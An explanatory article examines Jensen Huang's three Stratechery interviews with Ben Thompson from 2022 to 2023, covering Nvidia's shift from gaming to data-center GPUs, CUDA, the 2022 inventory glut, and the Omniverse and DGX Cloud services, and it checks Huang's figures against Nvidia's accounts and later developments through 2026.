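# Jensen Huang's Stratechery interviews with Ben Thompson, 2022 to 2023: accelerated computing and ChatGPT

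## The three interviews and where Nvidia stood at each

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run much of the world's AI, and was its chief executive when he gave three long interviews to Ben Thompson, the technology analyst who writes Stratechery. The interviews took place between March 2022 and March 2023. Two came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the third came about four months after. Together they record what the head of the leading AI chip company expected just before the AI boom, and how he explained it once it had started.

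All three Stratechery interviews took place around GTC, Nvidia's conference for software developers, which the company then held twice a year and Huang opened with a long presentation of new products. *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about Manufacturing Intelligence*, from March 2022, is largely about how Nvidia went from making graphics cards to being a computing company, and how much of that Huang had planned. *An Interview With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Building the Omniverse Cloud*, from September 2022, is mainly about Omniverse, Nvidia's platform for simulated 3D worlds, though Thompson also asked about a slump in sales and new US limits on selling chips to China. *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about AI's iPhone Moment*, from March 2023, takes its title from Huang's phrase for ChatGPT. It covers ChatGPT's effect on Nvidia's business, as well as DGX Cloud, a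 new service that rents out Nvidia's AI computers.

Thompson next interviewed Huang in May 2025. In Stratechery's *An Interview With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), he said these three were their only earlier talks, all over Zoom, and recalled Huang trying to make the world understand what GPU computing could do.

That is a seller's aim, and the interviews need to be read with it in mind. Huang gave each one just after launching the products under discussion. Stratechery "lightly edited" the transcripts. Thompson opened the first conversation by telling Huang "I'm a huge admirer" and recalling the Nvidia card he had bought as a student. But he also asked about the slump and the write-downs, and a week later he disputed part of Huang's answer in print. Huang gave his figures in conversation, and some are loose. In September 2022 he called Nvidia "almost a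 $10 billion dollar a quarter company", when its revenue had been $6.70 billion in the latest quarter and about $8.3 billion in its best ever. He is probably most reliable when he admits something embarrassing and least reliable when he predicts demand for the next product.

### GPUs, training and inference

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. The CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, does far fewer at a time but does each one quickly, and it works well for programs in which every step depends on the one before. Pictures suit the GPU because it can work out the color of each pixel separately. *Nvidia In the Valley*, an essay Thompson published on Stratechery the week after the second interview, gives the core count of Nvidia's top graphics cards of 2020 as 10,496 (a core is one of the small processors on the chip).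 A high-definition screen has about 2.07 million pixels, so each core handles roughly 200, and doubling the cores would halve that. Extra cores don't help with a chain of a thousand calculations in which each needs the previous answer.

Huang made the same comparison using threads, which are running sequences of instructions. He told Stratechery that a CPU core can keep two threads going, while an Nvidia GPU has 10,000 going at once. This somewhat overstates the GPU's advantage, because he compared a single core with a whole chip, and a server CPU can have dozens of cores. A GPU has so many threads because fetching data from memory takes much longer than calculating with it, so some threads can run while others wait for their data.

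This only works if memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second, is high enough. Huang traced Nvidia's attention to bandwidth back to its early graphics cards. A graphics chip repeatedly reads the same pixels, changes them and writes them back. Chips built for games already had much of what AI needed, because machine learning also requires high bandwidth to find patterns in enormous amounts of data.

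"Data-center GPU" usually means a GPU sold for servers, such as Nvidia's A100 (Ampere generation) or the later H100 (Hopper generation). Huang used the term more broadly. He told Stratechery that people are wrong to think of a GPU as a chip, because Nvidia's data-center product is eight chips wired together with their own cooling, weighing about 70 pounds and containing 35,000 components. A customer still has to find switches, network cards, cables, power equipment and floor space. Huang was explaining why Nvidia could not ship more GPUs simply by ordering more silicon, and the broader definition is useful for that explanation.

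Customers use these machines for two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, a program produces an AI model from data by adjusting the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its predictions get better. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. A company pays for training before the model has earned anything, and for inference every time somebody asks a question, so the inference bill grows with the number of users. A chip seller can therefore have a boom in one without the other. In March 2023 Huang said that both had jumped.

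### Gaming against data center

When Huang first spoke to Thompson, Nvidia had just finished a record year, with revenue up 61 percent to $26.91 billion in the twelve months to January 2022 (Nvidia, 2022). Gaming was still slightly larger than data center, according to figures in Windows Central's *NVIDIA sets revenue records for Q4 FY22*. By the second interview, data center brought in nearly twice as much as gaming, and it kept that lead into the third.

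| Interview | Latest quarter reported | Gaming | Data center | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | to January 2022 | $3.42 billion | $3.26 billion | Windows Central |
| September 2022 | to July 2022 | $2.04 billion | $3.81 billion | Nvidia |
| March 2023 | to January 2023 | $1.83 billion | $3.62 billion | Nvidia |

Data-center revenue overtook gaming revenue mostly because gaming revenue fell sharply. Over the year between the table's first and last rows, quarterly gaming revenue fell by $1.59 billion, while data-center revenue rose by $0.36 billion.

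ChatGPT came out during the quarter in the last row, yet data-center revenue fell 6 percent from the quarter before. So when Huang told Thompson in March 2023 that demand had stepped up, he was describing orders and phone calls. The surge had not yet appeared in Nvidia's published accounts. Data-center revenue is now $107.6 billion a quarter.

### The glut of 2022

Nvidia's gaming revenue boomed before it collapsed. During the pandemic, people bought new computers and had money to spare for better graphics cards. Cryptocurrency "miners" also bought GPUs and filled warehouses with them. Ethereum, the network behind the currency Ether, paid new coins to whoever solved certain mathematical puzzles first, a scheme known as proof of work, and GPUs were good at the puzzles. Nvidia noted in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*, beside the record gaming figures, that its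 cards could be used for mining. An unknown part of its "gaming" revenue therefore came from miners.

Demand from both groups fell in 2022. On August 8, Nvidia (2022) warned investors that revenue for the quarter to July would be $6.70 billion, against the $8.10 billion it had forecast in May. Gaming revenue had fallen 44 percent in three months. The company blamed lower "sell-in", meaning sales to the firms that make and distribute graphics cards rather than to players. Net income for the quarter was $656 million, down from $2.37 billion a year earlier, according to AutoTechInsight's *NVIDIA posts 3% y/y growth in Q2 FY 2023 revenue*.

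Then in September Ethereum switched to proof of stake, in which participants put up coins as a deposit instead of solving puzzles. According to Stratechery, that made whole mining operations worthless overnight. Miners couldn't use their GPUs for Bitcoin, which is mined with custom-built chips, so they sold many of them second-hand. The bad quarter had already ended by then, so the used cards cannot have caused it. But miners may well have stopped buying earlier, since a card bought that spring had only a few months to pay for itself.

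Nvidia now had too many cards, competing with used ones, just as it was about to launch a new generation, Ada Lovelace, that would make them harder to sell. So the company held Ada back, cut prices on the existing cards, and slowed shipments so that its partners could sell their existing stock. Huang told Stratechery that the result was "two fairly horrific quarters", and that the lesson from earlier slumps was to "take the hard medicine" quickly.

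He also said "I don't think we could have seen it", and that he would not have done anything differently. Thompson found this "a bit generous". Two analysts, Tae Kim and Doug O'Laughlin, had predicted the fall in Nvidia's share price earlier in 2022, although Thompson granted that it was probably too late to act by then, since Nvidia had ordered the extra cards in the middle of the pandemic. That is a better defense of Huang's conduct in 2022 than of the orders themselves. Ethereum's developers had been planning for years to abandon mining, and Nvidia had been through a smaller slump in 2018, when an earlier mining boom ended. A drop of this kind was fairly predictable, even if nobody could have known the month.

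Huang's better argument was about lead time, the delay between ordering chips and receiving them. Before the pandemic-era shortage it had been four months, he said, and it grew to a year and a half. Suppose a firm orders 100 units a month and sells all of them. Demand falls 30 percent, to 70 a month, and the firm notices at once and cuts its orders the same day. The orders it has already placed keep arriving, 30 too many each month, for as long as the lead time lasts:

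- at four months, 4 × 30 = 120 surplus units, or less than two months of sales at the new rate;
- at eighteen months, 18 × 30 = 540 surplus units, or nearly eight months of sales.

The firm is equally alert in both cases and suffers the same fall in demand. Only the delay differs. (The same sum applies to a shortage: if demand jumps by 30 percent, the firm with the long lead time falls 540 units behind before the first extra one arrives.)

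Thompson had thought Nvidia would avoid this sort of trouble because it is "fabless", meaning it designs chips and pays a foundry, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. He assumed that the factory's owner would bear the risk of it sitting idle. Huang answered that Nvidia had always been responsible for the wafers (the silicon discs from which a foundry cuts chips) from the moment it placed a purchase order. He said that Nvidia now had to order earlier, and that in a shortage everybody was "more than delighted" to commit. He considered it lucky that much of the capacity Nvidia had paid for in advance was for new products, including Ada and Hopper.

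### The write-downs and the AI boom

Nvidia still had to record a loss on part of the surplus. When a company no longer expects to sell its inventory for what it cost, it takes a write-down, lowering the inventory's value in its accounts. Nvidia took large write-downs in the second half of 2022, and Thompson found in the financial statements that a big share of them covered chips that did not exist yet, which Nvidia had promised to buy from TSMC. By March 2023 everyone was talking about an explosion in AI, and he called the mismatch between that and the write-downs one of his biggest conundrums. He wondered whether the explosion was overstated, whether the write-downs had simply come before ChatGPT, or whether the surplus chips were gaming chips that Nvidia could not turn into AI chips.

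Huang's reply rules out the last possibility, at least as a full explanation. He told Stratechery that Nvidia had written down gaming and data-center products because it was "expecting last year to be a lot bigger than it turned out". He called 2022 "unquestionably a disappointing year". If Nvidia did end up building the chips it had committed to, it would probably reverse some of the charges. But it had expected to sell a lot of Amperes, and Huang thought they were less and less likely to be needed because customers now wanted Hopper, which has circuits designed for the kind of model behind ChatGPT.

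He did not say how much of the losses came from each business, so it is hard to know how much weight to give his answer. Data-center revenue still rose 41 percent for the year, to a record $15.01 billion. The surplus was relative to very high expectations, and some of it was older chips that a new generation was replacing. Even so, a company has to base a write-down on its own sales forecast, and in the autumn of 2022, weeks before ChatGPT's release, Nvidia expected to sell fewer data-center chips than it had ordered.

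## Accelerated computing and CUDA

The graphics chips that Nvidia sold in the 1990s could only draw pictures, and AI researchers had no use for them. In the March 2022 interview, Huang explained how Nvidia turned them into general computing machines and why he thought the company also had to supply the software.

### From fixed functions to CUDA

The TNT, a late-1990s Nvidia graphics card that Thompson bought as a student, had what Huang called a fixed-function pipeline. Its circuits formed a row of stages, each of which did one job, such as laying a texture on a surface, and passed the result to the next. To get an effect that the stages didn't provide, a game had to send the picture through again, reading half-finished pixels back from memory each time.

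A chip that does one thing is very efficient, but Huang worried that such chips would become too easy to make. A screen has only so many pixels and there are only so many standard effects to build in, while engineers could fit more transistors on a chip every year. Eventually any company's chip would draw well enough, and Nvidia would be selling a commodity. This did happen at the cheap end of the market, where ordinary PCs now come with adequate graphics at no extra charge. Huang also objected on artistic grounds, because games all looked like the same blurry flight simulator.

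Nvidia's solution was the programmable shader, a small program that a game developer writes and the GPU runs, for instance to calculate the color of each pixel. But running these programs required extra circuits that games already on sale didn't use, so players were paying for hardware that didn't benefit them yet, in a market where rivals competed on price. Huang called this "the punishment" and said it kept Nvidia's gross margins under constant pressure. Nvidia got through this period because its chips were also the fastest at running old games.

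A shader is a program that does arithmetic, so in principle it can do arithmetic for other purposes. Huang told the podcasters Gilbert and Rosenthal (2023), in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, that Nvidia was already exploring medical scans and image processing in the days of Cg ("C for Graphics"), its first language for programming the chips. Cg failed, but Nvidia learned a lot from it. The chips had no shared memory, a small store on the chip that many processors can use at once, so they lost their speed sending intermediate results to main memory and back. GeForce FX, a card from the same period, also had many faults, but Huang was proud that it used 32-bit numbers where Microsoft's graphics standard specified 24-bit ones. These numbers followed the same rules as a CPU's, so a scientist could expect the same answer from either chip.

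CUDA followed in 2006. It lets programmers use the GPU through ordinary programming languages, without knowing anything about graphics.

Thompson asked whether this sequence had been planned, and Huang said that all of it "was done on purpose". The 32-bit decision is some evidence for this, because games didn't need it. But Thompson later wrote that much of the story "happened out of desperation", and AI was not part of the original plan. Huang told Gilbert and Rosenthal that CUDA's first users were researchers in fields such as molecular simulation. Nvidia was still struggling to make existing image-recognition methods run well on CUDA when AlexNet, a neural network that performed far better than those methods, appeared in 2012. Nvidia had set out to build a general-purpose GPU, and it was lucky that the chip turned out to be good for AI.

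### Keeping the chip busy

Programmable processors are useful only if they have work to do. Suppose, for illustration, a thread calculates for 4 ticks of the chip's clock and then waits 400 for data from memory. One thread keeps its processor busy about 1 percent of the time. About 100 threads taking turns keep it busy all the time, and a chip with 100 such processors needs 10,000 threads, which is Huang's figure. A CPU core needs only two threads because it seldom has to wait. Its designers devoted chip space to large stores of recently used data and to circuits that guess what the program will need next.

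Extra threads can keep a chip busy while it waits for data, but they don't help if memory delivers data too slowly overall. The A100's memory delivers about 2 trillion bytes a second, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf v1.0 Training Benchmarks*, or 500 billion four-byte numbers. A chip that can do 20 trillion calculations a second would have to use each number 40 times to stay busy. Shared memory makes this reuse possible, which is why its absence hurt Cg so badly.

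### The installed base

Nvidia then had to persuade people to write for CUDA. Huang's reasoning in March 2022 went as follows:

1. Developers want to write for machines that many people already own, an "installed base".
2. Old and new chips form a single installed base only if the same software runs on all of them.
3. So every Nvidia chip has to run CUDA, gaming cards included, and each generation has to stay compatible with the one before.

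This repeated the gamble on shaders, since gamers again paid for something most of them would never use. But it let a student with a gaming card write a program that would later run on a supercomputer. In spring 2026 Huang told the podcaster Patel, in *Jensen Huang*, that the installed base had reached several hundred million GPUs. He also said that Nvidia had lost money for most of CUDA's 20 years. He presumably meant on CUDA itself, because the company as a whole was usually profitable.

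The argument works well for anyone who writes software for other people to run, but much less well for a company that writes software for its own data centers, because it only needs its own machines to be compatible with each other. Such companies are now Nvidia's largest customers.

### One company for the whole stack

Huang also argued that Nvidia should design far more than the chip. Thompson had pointed out that in the PC era different companies made the chip, the operating system and the applications, and he asked why AI should be different. Huang's answer, put in order, was roughly this:

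1. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is a new way of making software, in which a person designs the structure and the machine tunes it by studying data.
2. The existing tools did not suit it. It needed a new processor, a new compiler (which turns a program into instructions for the chip), a new library of ready-made routines and a new framework in which to build models.
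3. These layers work well only if they fit each other.
4. So one company should design them all.

Huang's argument doesn't show that one company has to build the whole stack. Thompson asked him whether full integration was the only way or just something Nvidia happened to be well placed to do. Huang replied that deep learning "needed a brand new stack", which is a reason for new layers but not for any particular company to make them. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the frameworks he named, came from Meta and Google.

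Huang's claim that the layers need tuning together is better supported. NVIDIA reported that better software let A100s train models up to 2.1 times faster on MLPerf, an industry benchmark, than in the previous round. But one of the changes, which gave a 1.7-fold gain on a very large run, worked through PyTorch, so separate companies can evidently tune the layers together if they cooperate closely.

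Nvidia gave up its attempt to buy Arm in February 2022, a month before the interview. Arm designs the CPUs in most of the world's phones and licenses the designs to chip makers. Thompson asked why Nvidia had wanted to own Arm when it could take a license. Huang gave three reasons: Arm was up for sale, nothing like it would ever come up again, and Nvidia could have steered it toward CPUs for data centers, a market so much smaller in units than phones that Arm had little incentive to pursue it.

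None of these reasons implies that Nvidia's products needed Nvidia to own Arm. Huang's wish to steer Arm comes closest, but he added that Arm had since moved toward data centers anyway and had greatly improved its planned CPUs, which he credited partly to the companies' two years of talks. Nvidia kept a 20-year Arm license, as he confirmed in PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO talks Omniverse, metaverse, and autonomous vehicles*, and continued with Grace, its own Arm-based CPU for feeding data to GPUs. The case for the full stack therefore seems to support a weaker policy than the one he argued for. He stated this weaker policy himself in the same interview, saying that Nvidia should build what nobody else will build and use what already exists.

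### What "accelerated computing" means

Accelerated computing means moving the computationally heavy parts of a program from the CPU to a specialized processor and rewriting the software to suit that processor. The rewriting is most of the work. In September 2022 Huang told Stratechery that developers can't just write a program and compile it, as they would for a CPU. The rewritten program may run 20 or 50 times faster, and he cited a quantum computer simulator that ran 900 times faster.

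He distinguished accelerated computing from other kinds more sharply in March 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*. "Accelerated computing is not parallel computing," he said. Parallel computing means splitting a job among many processors that work at the same time. He said that 10 to 30 companies were selling it thirty years ago and that only Nvidia survived, because it never tried to get rid of the CPU. This account is flattering, since Nvidia was selling chips for games at that time. A single-purpose chip like the TNT also differs from accelerated computing, because it speeds up one task and can't be reprogrammed for another.

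The CPU has to stay because of Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up of a whole program when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction *p* of the running time gets *s* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*).

If a program runs for 100 minutes on a CPU and a GPU can do 95 percent of it 50 times faster, those 95 minutes shrink to 1.9. The other 5 minutes don't change, so the program takes 6.9 minutes and runs about 14.5 times faster. Even an infinitely fast GPU would leave those 5 minutes, which limits the speedup to 20 times. Keeping the original GPU and doubling the speed of the CPU brings the total down to 4.4 minutes, which is nearly 23 times faster. Huang told Stratechery that Nvidia buys the most expensive CPUs for its systems because a slow one "holds back millions of dollars of chips". Under the same law, the 900-fold example is unusual because it requires that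 less than about 0.11 percent of the original running time stay on the CPU.

Huang expects most heavy computing to move to GPUs eventually. Thompson doubted this in his August 2023 Stratechery article *Nvidia On the Mountaintop*. He argued that companies are lazy and already have CPU programs, so few will go to the trouble of converting them. He has been at least partly right. In March 2026 Huang was still describing ordinary business databases as something Nvidia was about to accelerate, though he now argued that AI agents will query them much faster than people do.

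### A million times in ten years

In his March 2022 keynote, Huang said that Nvidia had delivered "a million-x speed-up in AI" over the past decade. He usually equates Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, with a tenfold gain in speed every five years. That would be a hundredfold gain in ten years, which leaves a factor of 10,000 that Moore's law doesn't explain.

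NVIDIA's *Mega Factor* breaks down the million-fold speedup. It credits five generations of GPUs and their software with a factor of 1,000, and "scaling", the use of many chips together, with nearly 100,000, before adding the effects of AI itself. Those two figures multiply to nearly 100 million, so they can't be separate factors of a million-fold total. Nvidia's own example of scaling suggests that they overlap. Training ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, took nearly a month in 2015 on one Kepler-generation GPU, and later took less than half a minute on Selene, a supercomputer with thousands of A100s. The later run used better chips as well as more of them.

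The benchmark results that NVIDIA published for a single A100 make it possible to separate the two:

| Hardware | Time to train ResNet-50 | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| One Kepler GPU | about 43,200 minutes (a month) | |
| One A100 | 219 minutes | about 200 times |
| A large cluster of A100s | 0.4 minutes | about 550 times |

Using more chips therefore contributed more than improving each chip. Moore's law also accounts for part of the factor of 200. Kepler came out in 2012 and the A100 in 2020, and eight years of Moore's law at Huang's rate gives a factor of 40, which leaves a factor of about five for better design and software.

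A customer has to pay for every extra chip, even though chips in a large cluster can each do less work than they would alone. Selene has 4,480 A100s. If the record run used even 2,000 of them, each did only about a quarter of what it could do alone. An earlier result from NVIDIA (2019) also cut the training time for ResNet-50, from eight hours on one machine to 80 seconds on a cluster of the same V100 GPUs. That 360-fold gain came from more chips, faster connections and better software.

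An Nvidia manager gave a more straightforward explanation in VentureBeat's *Nvidia says its GPU chip is a giant leap forward for computing*. The manager said GPUs had become 1,000 times more powerful and anyone could now rent 1,000 machines. Those two factors do multiply to a million. Some of Huang's other examples involve a different kind of gain. BigDATAwire (2022) quoted him on a weather model that makes predictions 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a conventional simulation. The model predicts from patterns in data instead of working through the physics, so it does a different and much smaller calculation.

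A million-fold speedup is a believable estimate of how much faster a well-funded lab could train a model in 2022 than in 2012, but it is at least 1,000 times too high as an estimate of the improvement in Nvidia's chips.

### Customers who make their own chips

A week after the second interview, Thompson argued in Stratechery that all of Nvidia's largest customers would end up designing their own chips. Meta had its own networking and data-center designs, so it needed a lot of chips but not a complete Nvidia system. It was paying Nvidia's high margins for those chips and had therefore started developing its own, as Google had earlier. Nvidia hoped to build a market for complete systems among other customers before the largest ones left.

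Google's chip is the tensor processing unit, or TPU. Its main part is a large grid of circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, the operation that makes up most of the work in AI. Patel argued for the TPU by asking Huang why AI would need a GPU's flexibility if it is the same multiplication over and over. This is close to Huang's own point about the 1990s, that a chip that does fewer things does them more efficiently. Huang replied that multiplication is not all of AI. He said that Moore's law now brings only about 25 percent improvement a year, and that the big leaps come from new algorithms, which are easier to invent on a chip that people can freely program.

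I think that is a good reply to somebody proposing a TNT for AI, but the TPU is programmable too, if less so. Patel noted that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, by his count two of the top three models, had trained on TPUs. Around the end of 2025, Nvidia itself licensed the designs of Groq, a start-up whose more specialized chips produce answers with very little delay, to run beside its GPUs. Thompson reminded Huang that a year earlier Huang had presented GPUs as covering the whole range.

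Huang told Patel that Nvidia's margin is about 70 percent, while the companies that help customers make their own chips take 65 percent. If both chips cost $30 to make and perform equally, Nvidia's sells for $100 and the other for about $86, saving the customer 14 percent. Huang also challenged Amazon to use public benchmarks to prove the 40 percent advantage it claims for its AI chip, Trainium. He dismissed the growth of both rivals as coming from a single customer, Anthropic, which he called "a unique instance, not a trend."

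By November that was harder to maintain. 刘 (2026) reported in *谷歌加速挑战英伟达* that Google had nearly 100 TPU customers, including trading firms, retailers and universities. Google had begun selling TPUs for customers to use in their own buildings, and Oracle planned to rent them out from 2027. TPUs already run in Meta's data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Measured in money, though, Huang still has a point. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that Anthropic's filing to go public tied roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments to TPUs. Amazon has also been expanding the supply of Trainium, but the head of Google's cloud business said in September that its TPU business was twice the size of its nearest cloud rival's chip business, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*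 (2026).

Thompson was right that the giants would build their own chips, but they have not stopped buying Nvidia's. The analyst Parekh forecast TPU sales of $138 billion for 2028, well below what Nvidia's data-center business already takes in over a year. Huang says the big cloud providers keep buying because they rent most of their GPUs to other companies, and those companies want CUDA. Thompson did not foresee that Google would become a direct competitor, selling chips to the company he had used as his example.

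### Software that could replace CUDA

In March 2023 Thompson asked about another threat to Nvidia. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, which passes the work on to CUDA. If PyTorch could pass the work to another company's chip just as well, developers might not notice the difference, and Nvidia's installed base would no longer protect it. Meta was helping PyTorch move toward this, and AMD and Intel had strong reasons to want it.

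When Thompson asked whether Nvidia would lose its pricing power, Huang hardly engaged with the question. He said that a great company does things that others can't, that he was happy for his partners to succeed with or without CUDA, and that if somebody else had the best answer, "so be it".

Huang gave Patel a better answer in 2026. Patel had pointed out that the largest customers write their own kernels, the small programs that do the work on the chip, and that OpenAI has its own language for them, Triton, as part of software that can also target other chips. Huang said that Nvidia contributes heavily to Triton, and that its engineers often make an AI laboratory's software run two or three times faster because nobody knows the chips better. That speedup is worth a great deal to a company with billions of dollars of GPUs. But a rival can build up or hire such expertise, whereas Nvidia's installed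 base took twenty years to build.

In October 2026 Google released TorchTPU, free software that lets PyTorch code run on TPUs without being rewritten, as 刘 reported. This is nearly what Thompson had described. It is too early to know how well TorchTPU performs on difficult jobs, and companies that leave CUDA still face costs in adapting and moving their software. AI may reduce those costs further. Patel argued that AI is becoming especially good at writing kernels because a computer can immediately check whether a kernel is correct and how fast it runs. Huang answered that Nvidia uses a lot of AI to write its own kernels, but its competitors can do that too.

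## Omniverse and Nvidia's cloud services

If Nvidia's largest customers were going to make their own chips, as Thompson expected, Nvidia needed other products and customers. It announced Omniverse Cloud, for simulated 3D worlds, in September 2022 and DGX Cloud, for AI, in March 2023. Both services are slightly surprising, given Huang's rule that Nvidia should use what already exists.

### A live database of 3D objects

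Huang told Stratechery that the core of Omniverse is Nucleus, a database that holds a description of every object in a shared 3D world. The descriptions are written in USD (Universal Scene Description), a format from the film studio Pixar. Everyone works on the same live copy, so if an engineer in one country moves a machine, a colleague in another sees it move. Huang compared Nucleus to Dropbox "except it's live", and to Snowflake, which rents out business databases in the cloud.

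People and machines see this world through what Huang called viewports. A viewport computes how the objects in the database appear from one position. For a person in a virtual-reality headset, the result is a picture. For a simulated self-driving car, it is what the car's sensors would pick up. Nvidia's DRIVE Sim, for cars, and Isaac Sim, for robots, are both viewports.

The database can be far away as long as it is large and reliable, but a viewport has to be close to its user because the picture in a headset must keep up with the wearer's head movements. Huang imagined a "graphics delivery network" of GPUs near users, with a round trip of about ten milliseconds. A signal in optical fiber travels roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the GPU would have to be less than 1,000 kilometers away to leave any time for rendering.

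Huang used the example of a wall to explain how Omniverse differs from an ordinary game. In most games, artists work out a room's lighting in advance and store it with the room, which developers call baking. If a player knocks down a wall, daylight should flood in, but the stored lighting is still that of a closed room, so the scene looks wrong. Omniverse uses ray tracing, which follows lines of sight from the viewer into the scene and from surface to surface until they reach a light source. The GPU repeats this for every frame, so once the wall is gone, some of the lines reach the sun and the floor brightens, even if no artist planned for it. Ray tracing takes an enormous amount of computation, which is one reason Nvidia, as a GPU company, likes it.

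His other example was a screw. In a game, a screw only has to look right, but a manufacturer needs its true dimensions because the real screw has to fit into an engine. In Omniverse, the supplier would create one exact description of the screw for all its customers to use. Suppose 20 suppliers each sell one part to manufacturers that use six different design programs, each with its own format. The suppliers have to prepare 120 versions. With one format that all six programs can read, they prepare 20.

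Thompson asked how the two ideas fit together, since software that invents a world as it runs won't produce a carefully measured screw. Huang replied that Omniverse would hold both. Parts come from libraries and stay exact, while the movements of robots, for instance, are computed afresh in every session. A company could try out many factory layouts, see how each affects output, and discard the simulations. Such a simulated copy of a real factory is usually called a digital twin.

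Game engines, the software on which developers build games, also draw 3D worlds. Huang said that they depend on material artists prepared beforehand, whereas Omniverse is meant to simulate everything. This is a difference of degree, since games were adopting ray tracing too. Omniverse differs more clearly from a consumer metaverse, a virtual world where people meet and play. Huang wanted other companies to build metaverses on Nvidia's engines, and said Nvidia "absolutely will not build a video game" and would not host a social network or a virtual world.

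### Three things to sell

Huang expected to make money from Omniverse at three levels:

- **Hardware:** GPUs and complete computers, in clouds, in customers' own buildings and close to users.
- **Database:** Nucleus, which a customer could run itself, as with software from Oracle or SAP, or rent in the cloud, as with Snowflake.
- **Viewports:** free for most consumer applications, such as games and social networks, but with a charge per engine for industrial simulation.

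A week later Thompson wrote in Stratechery that Nvidia was building a cloud "for a world that doesn't yet exist". Somebody would have to create all the 3D objects and experiences and persuade whole markets that they needed them. Nvidia had faced a similar problem with CUDA, but it could put CUDA on every gaming card it sold. It had no comparable way to get a million suppliers to describe parts such as screws.

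### What became of Omniverse

Thompson's doubts have held up well in the case of the database. In *Clarification on the future direction, deployment requirements, and licensing*, an undated thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a customer asked whether Nucleus had a future. The reply, apparently from Nvidia, first calls Nucleus strategic and actively supported, but later says that it gets security patches and that "feature development has been paused." It adds that Nucleus isn't designed for high availability. Only one controller can run its database, so a backup can't take over instantly if it fails. Huang had told Thompson that the database had to be resilient and distributed, on an industrial scale.

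Nvidia is now building Storage APIs, which connect Omniverse to storage that companies already use, such as Amazon's or Microsoft's. According to the same reply, the APIs are designed for high availability but so far do only part of what Nucleus does.

Omniverse Cloud became Omniverse on DGX Cloud, which Nvidia describes as a managed platform for streaming 3D applications and running industrial simulations. Nvidia's documentation, *Omniverse on DGX Cloud*, explains how to connect to the service through Microsoft's Azure and how to attach a customer's own Nucleus server. Customers who attach their own server would keep the database while Nvidia hosted the viewports. In 2022, Huang had said that the first part of Omniverse Cloud was putting Nucleus in the cloud.

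Nvidia has also stopped charging for the software. Companies using Omniverse in production used to need a subscription, listed at $4,500 per GPU per year, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Quietly Makes Omniverse Free for Production Use* (2026). Since May 2026, they have had to pay only if they want Nvidia's support. According to StorageReview, Nvidia dropped the fee because subscriptions were tiny compared with its data-center business and discouraged developers whose simulations would otherwise use a lot of GPUs. If that's right, hardware was the only one of Huang's three levels that mattered much commercially.

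NVIDIA's published accounts don't show how much Omniverse earned. Its *Q227 Revenue by Market Platform Slides*, which go up to July 2026, have no line for Omniverse or DGX Cloud. The closest category in earlier accounts was "professional visualization", which is mostly graphics cards for workstations. NVIDIA reported $760 million for that category in the quarter to October 2025, about 1.3 percent of total revenue, but this included sales of a new desktop AI computer.

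BMW plans factories with Omniverse. The manufacturer Wistron uses it for an $800 million plant in Fort Worth that makes AI computers, according to NVIDIA (2026). Nvidia advertises a 10 percent energy saving there, but credits it to Omniverse and two other products together. Agility Robotics uses Isaac Sim to train its humanoid robot Digit, which the logistics company GXO and the parts maker Schaeffler have put to work, according to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026). StorageReview reports that Nvidia released a design in March 2026 for simulating the power, cooling and networks of giant AI data centers before construction.

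These are mostly Nvidia's own success stories, so they show that the uses exist but not how common they are. The uses also have a narrower purpose than the 2022 plan. A robot maker needs a good simulator, but not a worldwide library of parts or a connection to anyone else's virtual world. In October 2025, Nvidia withdrew the Launcher, the program people had used to install Omniverse. NVIDIA's *Omniverse Launcher (Deprecated)* directs developers to separate components for building their own applications.

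### The rule against duplication

Thompson first asked about a cloud in March 2022, wondering whether most people would one day rent Nvidia's products from the company. Huang replied that if Nvidia ever offered services, it would run them on the GPUs in everybody's clouds, "in addition to building something ourselves, if we have to." He said Nvidia would use other companies' clouds just as it uses their x86 CPUs. If something was missing, Nvidia might ask others to make it, and it might make it itself only if they didn't want to.

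Omniverse Cloud fits the rule, because nobody else was offering a shared live database of 3D objects. But the rule doesn't distinguish between products other companies avoid because they are hard to build and products they avoid because few customers want them. Huang still had good reason to trust the rule, since CUDA had once looked like a product nobody wanted.

DGX Cloud is harder to reconcile with the rule, because cloud providers were already renting out Nvidia's GPUs. In March 2023 Thompson suggested that Huang had half announced the service a year earlier, and Huang laughed and left Thompson to "decode" that. Huang argued that customers should get the same complete Nvidia system on every cloud, as they could when buying a computer from Dell or HP. He thought the clouds lacked Nvidia's full stack, tuned by Nvidia's engineers.

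### How DGX Cloud worked

The cloud provider ran the data center, and Nvidia worked with the provider's engineers to integrate its software into their systems. Nvidia sold time on the computers under its own name, and customers reached them through a browser. Huang told Stratechery that the provider also gained from these sales and remained free to sell its own Nvidia-based services. A customer that already had an agreement with a provider could use that agreement; otherwise, Nvidia would suggest a provider.

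At launch, the price started at $36,999 a month for a computer with eight GPUs. That is about $6.30 per GPU per hour if the computer runs all month, and more per hour of use if it sometimes sits idle.

Oracle was the first to host Nvidia's cloud services, with Microsoft and Google to follow. Thompson theorized that Oracle had the most to gain because it was behind its rivals, and that it was willing to install everything, including Nvidia's networking and management software. Amazon, by contrast, had invested heavily in Nitro, its own system for doing some of the same work. Huang gave nearly the same explanation more politely, saying he had started with Oracle because "there was just a lot more compatibility there". He denied that Amazon's absence meant much and said it was hard to set everybody up at once.

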